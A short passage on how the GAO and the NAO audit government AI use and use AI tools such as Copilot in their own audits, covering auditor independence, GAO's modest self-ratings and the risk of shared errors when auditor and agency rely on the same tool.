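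General guidance threatens auditors' independence much less than help with a particular system does. Auditors who advised a department on the design of its fraud model should take no part in auditing it. GAO requires at least two independent sources for each practice in its general guidance, which gives some protection because the standard does not rest on GAO's opinion alone.

Both offices also use AI in their own work, which can help them judge agencies' claims. The NAO plans to start measuring the costs and benefits of its AI tools in 2027–28. If it finds that time saved on drafting does not reduce the cost of an audit, it will have good reason to question a department that claims large savings from similar tools.

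GAO has promised to meet the standards it applies to agencies, but it doesn't yet meet all of them. It asks agencies how much risk they will tolerate, but as of August 2026 it had not decided how much AI risk it would tolerate itself. It faulted CISA for failing to document where a tool's data came from, though its own framework for recording data sources was not yet in place. GAO rated itself "foundational", the lowest of three levels, on data and infrastructure, and "developing" on the other four areas it assessed. These ratings are self-reported, but they are more believable because they are modest.

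AI mistakes could also get into audit findings. GAO's strategy requires staff to review AI-generated content before using it in an audit, base it on sources that others can check, and disclose it. Human review may not catch an error that appears in both the agency's work and the auditor's. The NAO is rolling out Microsoft's Copilot, which is also the main approved AI tool in British central government. If a department used Copilot to summarise a thousand complaints and the NAO used it to check the summary, both could miss the same complaints. Auditors could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the original complaints.
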